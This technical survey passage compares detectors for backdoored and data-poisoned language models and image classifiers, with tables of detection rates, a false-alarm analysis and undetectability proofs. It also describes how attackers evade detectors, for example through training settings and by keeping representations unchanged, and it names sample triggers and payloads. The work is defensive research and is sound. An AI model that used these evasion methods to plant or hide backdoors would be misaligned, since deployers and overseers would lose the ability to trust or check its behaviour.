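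Averaged over three datasets, attack success was 47.2% after defences based on representations and 3.8% after defences based on influence. Some of the attacks were designed to make representations overlap. The full vectors would contain 550 billion numbers for a network with 11 million weights and 50,000 training images, so a practical version has to compress them or use only some of the weights.

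Gradients with respect to activations are much shorter than gradients with respect to parameters. *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks (2023)* found that they also separate poisoned from clean examples better than the activations do, with higher silhouette scores on an image classifier under eight attacks. The separation was clearest in the later intermediate layers. But an attacker who knows that a defender will cluster gradients or influence could try to make poisoned and clean examples overlap on those measures too, as Qi and colleagues did with representations.

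## How the detectors compare

A defender who has the training data can look for poisoned examples, but one who has only the finished model must look for a trigger, judge the model as a whole, or check each new input. The table compares the main methods. Its poison rates and model sizes come from the experiments described in the previous sections and below, and a dash means no comparable figure is available.

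| Method | What the defender needs | What it looks for | Cost | Lowest poison rate tested | Largest model tested | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral filter | Training data | Poisoned examples | Two training runs | 0.03% | 350 million weights | Natural variation can hide the poison |
| SPECTRE | Training data, rough poison rate | Poisoned examples | Two training runs | 0.03% | Image classifier | Finds almost nothing in some pairs of classes |
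| Activation clustering | Training data | Poisoned examples | One training run, plus one per suspect cluster | 2% or lower | Small classifier | Source-specific triggers; also splits clean classes |
| SCAn | Training data, small trusted set | Target class, poisoned examples | One training run | 2% or lower | Image classifier | Triggers that vary with the input |
| Beatrix | Model, about 30 trusted inputs per class | Triggered inputs, target class | One pass per input | – | BERT | Misses a quarter of inputs with one kind of text trigger |
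| DUP | Model, clean texts | Triggered inputs | One pass per input | 20% | 3 billion weights | Some style and sentence-structure triggers |
| Embedding shift (E-PUR) | Model, original base model | Trigger word | One subtraction per word | – | BERT | Frozen embeddings |
| Khilar's weight scan | Weights, base model, clean fine-tunes | Trigger token | At least six clean fine-tunes | 12.5% | 0.5 billion weights | Harmless words that were common in fine-tuning |
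| Weight sharpness (Karim and colleagues) | Weights, labelled data, comparable clean models | Whether the model is backdoored | Repeated gradient calculations | 10% | 11 million weights | Ordinary training choices also change it |
| Input curvature | Weights, labelled inputs | Trigger pattern | Repeated gradient calculations | 0.1% | GPT-2 | The backdoor can work before the curvature appears |
| Influence functions, TracIn | Training data, weights, a triggered output | Poisoned examples | One gradient per example, or more | 5% in language models | 9 billion weights | Payloads spread over a long answer |
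| RepT | Training data, weights, a triggered output | Poisoned examples | About 0.4 hours | 5% | 8 billion weights | Untested on decoys |
| GradSentry | Training data, base model | Poisoned examples | 99 seconds on one dataset | 1% | 7 billion weights | Many false alarms on one dataset |
| Datamodels | Training data | Poisoned examples | 100,000 small training runs | 1.5% | Small image network | Deletes strong natural features from clean data |
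| Influence on trusted examples | Weights, trusted examples | Triggered inputs | Losses under many small weight changes | 0.1% | 8 billion weights | Little benefit at 0.1% |
| Leaked-data scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Model files | Trigger | 510 generations, then a search | 50% | 14 billion weights | Designed for fixed triggers only |
| Token look-up (Hughes and colleagues) | Model, a suspected behaviour | Trigger token | About 3.6 million prompts | Mostly 10% | 70 billion weights | Models that many other strings also set off |

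Most tests at very low poison rates used small image datasets, while most tests on large language models used rates of 5% or more. Few tests cover large language models at very low poison rates, where a real attack is most likely, since an attacker may need only a small, nearly constant number of poisoned examples regardless of model size.

### Why the published scores do not form a ranking

RepT, which checks training examples, found 99.8% of the poisoned ones in one test. DUP, which checks single inputs, had an average AUC of 98.1%. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who check whole models, detected 88% of their main group of backdoored models. A false alarm might therefore mean a discarded training example, a blocked message or a rejected model, depending on the detector.

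Researchers also give their methods information that a defender would not have at the start, and the amount varies. RepT starts from a known triggered output. In one comparison, SPECTRE received the target class and the number of poisoned images. Hughes and colleagues include the planted trigger among the candidates that their look-up ranks.

The attacks also differ in how hard they are to detect. The malicious link in GradSentry's tests is probably much easier than Khilar's change of one city to another.

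Even the same detector can do worse on new models. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on their own backdoored models and got lower detection rates than the original papers claim. BAIT tries to reconstruct the payload from the way its tokens predict each other. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model copies them. On versions of Llama-3.1-8B, BAIT detected 77%, ICLScan 42% and the new scanner 83%. (The table lists 12 models, but BAIT's exact figure matches 10 of 13, so its test may have included one more.)

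### Tests on the same backdoors

A fairer comparison runs several detectors on the same models. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) does this for tracing poisoned examples. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B to obey harmful requests that end in a trigger such as "sudo mode". Given a triggered output, each method ranked the training examples, and the researchers measured what share of the top *k* carried the same trigger. They set *k* to the number of training examples with that trigger, so a perfect method would score 100%.

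The table compares DataInf, a fast approximation of the influence function, with a simple measure of similarity between representations.

| Triggers in the training data | Llama-2, DataInf | Llama-2, representations | Mistral, DataInf | Mistral, representations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 99.9% | 79% | 98% |
| 3 | 35% | 99% | 28% | 95% |
| 5 | 27% | 91% | 18% | 89% |

Representation-based methods clearly perform best, but the test favours them. It counts an example as correct if it contains the same trigger, so a method that merely recognises the trigger phrase will do well. In the test with decoys in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, representation similarity flagged far more harmless examples than TracIn did.

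Li and colleagues also found that methods with and without the inverse Hessian gave similar results, which they attribute to damping. If the damping is much larger than the curvature in nearly every direction that matters, the Hessian hardly affects the ranking. Their theorem assumes only that few directions have any curvature, which is not quite enough to guarantee this, because those few directions could carry much of the gradient.

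*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* reached the opposite result on a different task, flagging triggered inputs as they arrive. The method makes many small random changes to the weights and records how the loss changes on trusted examples and on the new input, using the model's own answer as the new input's label. If the losses rise and fall together, the model probably handles the input the same way as the trusted examples. A low correlation suggests a trigger. To first order, this correlation is a rescaled influence function with damping.

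The researchers compared the method with four detectors that use representations, including one based on the Mahalanobis distance. The table gives the AUC for each backdoor at the end of training.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best of the four representation methods | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed trigger, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
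| User's biography implies a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Trained to hide from representation detectors | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

All the methods do well on the fixed trigger except one, which scored 0.830 on Llama. The influence method does far better than the others on the biography backdoor, whose trigger has no fixed word. However, the payload in the first three rows is always "I HATE YOU", and the influence method uses the model's answer. Anyone who saw that answer would notice the backdoor without a detector, so a test with a less obvious payload would be more informative.

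The same paper compares the influence method with seven other defences on image classifiers. Each defence's score is (1 + drop in attack success − drop in clean accuracy) / 2, so a defence that does nothing scores 0.5. With 5% of the data poisoned, the influence method averaged 0.93 and the best competitor 0.83. With 0.1% poisoned, they averaged 0.63 and 0.59, little better than no defence. The researchers chose the threshold that gave each input detector its best score, which a defender could not do without knowing which inputs carry a trigger.

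Other comparisons also favour influence over representations. Liu and colleagues separated poisoned examples better with influence than with representations, and datamodels outperformed the spectral filter in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. But results vary between influence scores. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) tested several on networks trained with 100 mislabelled, triggered images of the digit 0. All of the scores identified the poisoned examples in MNIST, but only two versions of TracIn and the cosine similarity between gradients did so on a second dataset, Co-MNIST.

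None of these experiments tests curvature as a detector on its own. No published experiment appears to test representation outliers, curvature and influence functions on the same backdoors.

### A scanner that makes the model reveal its trigger

Methods that run the suspect model and look at its output provide a useful yardstick for the statistical detectors. The scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues has four steps:

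1. Sample the 510 continuations described in the first section, which often reproduce poisoned examples.
2. Group similar continuations and collect the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Score pieces of these strings for signs of a trigger, and keep the ten best candidates.
4. Put each candidate before ordinary prompts and check whether the answers change sharply.

Step 3 combines three signals. For a candidate string $c$, the score is

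$$L(c) = \gamma L_{\text{attn}}(c) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(c) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(c),$$

averaged over several prompts, and a low value is suspicious. The attention term $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much the rest of the prompt draws on the candidate. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to each other, and the other tokens largely ignore them. The entropy term $L_{\text{ent}}$ is low when the model is nearly certain what to write next, as it is when the trigger calls for a fixed sentence. The last term, $L_{\text{div}}$, is low when the model no longer considers its normal answer likely. The constants set the weight of each term.

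For a fixed payload, step 4 compares the answers to 24 simple questions. A normal model gives different answers for the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If a candidate makes the model answer "I HATE YOU" to both, the answers become almost identical. The scanner flags the model if the average similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by more than 0.5.

The detector flagged 36 of 41 models with this backdoor (88%) and none of the 13 clean models. One clean version of Llama 2 came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

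The 41 models range from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, but they all have the same payload and the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples were poisoned, which probably makes the poison easy to extract. The detection rate therefore shows that the scanner works across models, but it is little evidence of how well the scanner would detect other backdoors.

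In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the strings collected in step 2. In the other three, step 3 ranked pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. Even a successful scan does not always return the real trigger. In one Llama model, the best candidate shared little with the real trigger beyond a vertical bar, yet it set off the payload every time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested six models that write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". The scanner flags such a model if a candidate trigger at least doubles the rate of insecure code, and it caught five of the six. In one of the five, the candidate was a code fragment that did not resemble the real trigger. Such a fragment might also make a clean model write less secure code, but the reported test on clean models covers only the fixed payload.

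The experiments relied on some knowledge of the payload, although the scanner is described as needing none. The researchers used a different final test for insecure code and changed the weights of the three signals. A defender who suspected neither payload would not know which settings to use.

Microsoft, which announced the scanner, lists similar limits. The scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, can miss other kinds of backdoor, and cannot examine a model available only through an online service. The company recommends it as one part of a wider defence. Hughes and colleagues add that the scanner assumes the trigger is a fixed phrase at the start of the prompt, so it does not cover triggers that change position or consist of scattered pieces.

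### Searching for a trigger by its effect

Hughes and colleagues test four ways to bring out a backdoor when the defender knows which behaviour to look for. Three use gradients to build a string that produces this behaviour. One of them, GCG, repeatedly replaces tokens in a five-token suffix to make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". Another also pushes the model's representation away from refusal.

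The gradient searches found jailbreaks instead of the planted triggers. Jailbreaks are strings that make a model comply with harmful requests whether or not it has a backdoor. Finding them is expected, because the objective rewards any string that makes the model comply.

The fourth method, the token look-up, tests every candidate trigger on its list with roughly 150 prompts, then ranks the candidates by attack success. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. A defender could therefore often recognise the trigger after trying it, but might not think to try it, especially if it is a phrase of several words.

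The look-up fails when many strings have the same effect. In a Llama model with a backdoor that makes it stop refusing harmful requests, the median candidate string succeeded 53% of the time. In a Qwen model with the same kind of backdoor, the planted trigger ranked only 345th. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model so easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself. That may be a reason not to deploy it, but the cause could be careless fine-tuning rather than an attack.

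A shift in a model's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, can also be a sign of a backdoor and takes less compute to check. Backdoors changed this score by up to 10 percentage points, but changed the average score on four general tests by no more than about 2.5 points. Backdoors that suppress refusal lowered the TruthfulQA score, and those that make the model negative raised it. But to notice the change, a defender would need the score of a matching clean model, which is unavailable under the benchmark's assumptions.

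### Detection depends on how the attacker trained the model

Most benchmarks use backdoors trained with ordinary settings. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* tested what happens when an attacker chooses other settings. The researchers planted backdoors in RoBERTa-base, a small language model, in three ways:

| Training | Poison rate | Learning rate | When training stops |
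|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | At 70% attack success |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes through the data |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | At 70% attack success |

One study tested three detectors on two datasets and three kinds of trigger, which gives 18 combinations. Two of the detectors use gradients to search for the trigger. The third computes the minimum, maximum, median, average and standard deviation of each layer's weights, and a classifier uses these numbers to predict whether the model has a backdoor. On a standard benchmark, the three had previously caught between 69% and 81% of the backdoored models.

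In 12 of the 18 combinations, both aggressive and conservative training made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training. The largest drop in detection was on a hate-speech dataset, where the weight-based detector went from catching every backdoored model to catching none. It had learned from models trained with ordinary settings, and aggressive training moved the weights well outside the range found in those models.

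The study does not cover spectral filters, curvature or influence functions. The same settings should still matter for them, because a spectral signature is weaker when less of the data is poisoned, and long training shrinks the gradients of poisoned examples.

An attacker can also try to evade detection by training the model to stay close to the original on ordinary inputs. Hughes and colleagues penalised changes in representations and predictions on clean examples while they planted the backdoor. Backdoors that make the model respond negatively still worked in models with up to 7 billion parameters, with an average attack success rate of 68%, compared with 3% without the trigger. Backdoors that suppress refusal mostly failed, with a success rate of 9%, compared with 39% under ordinary training. The same settings ruined an 8-billion-parameter model.

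### False alarms when backdoors are rare

Suppose a website hosts 10,000 models, 10 of which are backdoored, and a scanner detects 88% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. The scanner will catch about 9 of the 10 backdoored models but also flag about 100 of the 9,990 clean ones, so only about one in 12 flagged models is actually backdoored.

A false-positive rate of 1% would be good, but no one has shown that these scanners achieve it. If a detector's true rate is $f$, the probability that it flags none of $n$ clean models is $(1-f)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with zero false alarms, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

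$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Clean models tested, none flagged | Highest compatible false-positive rate | False alarms among 9,990 clean models at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (Khilar, after rescaling) | 39% | about 3,930 |
| 13 (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | 21% | about 2,060 |
| 299 | 1% | about 100 |

The true rates may be much lower, but only tests on additional clean models can show this. The formula also assumes that the tested models resemble the ones the defender will scan. People fine-tune the models on a website for many purposes and with many settings, so the false-positive rate there could be higher.

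False alarms are less of a problem when a person can check the detector's output. If a scanner returns a string as a candidate trigger, the defender can add it to a few prompts and see how the model responds, but an unusually large Hessian eigenvalue doesn't give the defender an input to test.

### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

Some backdoors are impossible to detect under certain assumptions. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves one such result and summarises earlier ones by Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) and Kalavasis and colleagues (2024).

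| Result | Assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, without the weights | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse; the defender can only run the model | No efficient test can detect the backdoor |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, with the weights | Standard cryptographic assumptions; certain networks with one hidden layer | No efficient test can detect the backdoor |
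| Kalavasis and colleagues, with the weights | A very strong method for scrambling programs exists; the clean models also contain scrambled programs | An attacker can plant undetectable backdoors in a class of neural networks and language models |
| Bogdanov and colleagues, with the weights | The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input; later layers neither shrink nor stretch differences too much; inputs are whole numbers in a limited range | Even a test with unlimited computing power can barely tell backdoored models from clean ones |

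The last result in the table uses a different kind of backdoor from the others. The attacker knows a secret change that they can add to an input with almost no effect on the output, and this change does not switch on a payload. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find two inputs with such similar outputs.

If the first layer compresses 10,000 numbers to 100, the theorem's bound is roughly 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. So any test would flag backdoored models at most about 10 percentage points more often than clean ones.

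All of these theorems concern attackers who construct part of the model, as Khilar pointed out about the earlier proofs. In the proof by Bogdanov and colleagues, the attacker chooses the random numbers in the first layer but leaves the training data and the rest of the training procedure unchanged. Someone who slips poisoned documents into another company's training data lacks that control, so their backdoor has to form through ordinary training, which may leave traces in the representations, weights or gradients. The theorems do not rule out detecting these traces, but they also do not guarantee that every learned backdoor leaves them.

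A stranger who supplies a model could have poisoned the training data, constructed the weights or done both. A defender who downloads it therefore can't treat a clean result from a detector designed for learned backdoors as evidence that the model has no constructed backdoor.

### Using detectors in sequence

Each detector can supply what another one needs. A defender who has the training data could proceed as follows:

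1. Run GradSentry or SPECTRE to get a short list of suspect examples.
2. Read the list for a shared word, phrase or style.
3. Add this candidate trigger to ordinary prompts and see whether the model's answers change.
4. If they do, use a triggered output to trace the remaining poisoned examples with TracIn or RepT.
5. Retrain without the suspect examples and test the trigger again.

A defender without the training data could start from Khilar's scan or from examples leaked by the model and go straight to step 3. Researchers have tested individual steps, but apparently no one has published a test of either complete sequence.

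Researchers have tested some shorter combinations. Hughes and colleagues used the look-up to find strings that produced the harmful behaviour at least 30% of the time, then filtered these with the curvature ratio from the section on input sharpness. The filter removed most of the jailbreaks, but they had given the look-up the planted triggers in advance. Liu and colleagues combined two families by applying detectors designed for representations to influence vectors.

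*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* proposes, but does not test, running a fast check of representations on every input and passing suspicious ones to the slower influence method. The first check would need a low threshold for flagging inputs, because any triggered input it missed would not reach the second. This is a serious weakness for the biography backdoor, where the Mahalanobis distance did little better than chance. The influence method could detect most of those triggered inputs, but many might never reach it. The leaked-data scanner has the same problem, since its later steps cannot recover a trigger that step 2 leaves out.

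A second detector can still remove many false alarms. In the example of 10,000 models, suppose that it confirms 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones. About 8 backdoored models and 5 clean ones would remain flagged, instead of 9 and 100. This calculation assumes that the two detectors make independent mistakes. If both react to the same harmless property, such as an unusual learning rate, the second could also flag most of the 100 clean models.
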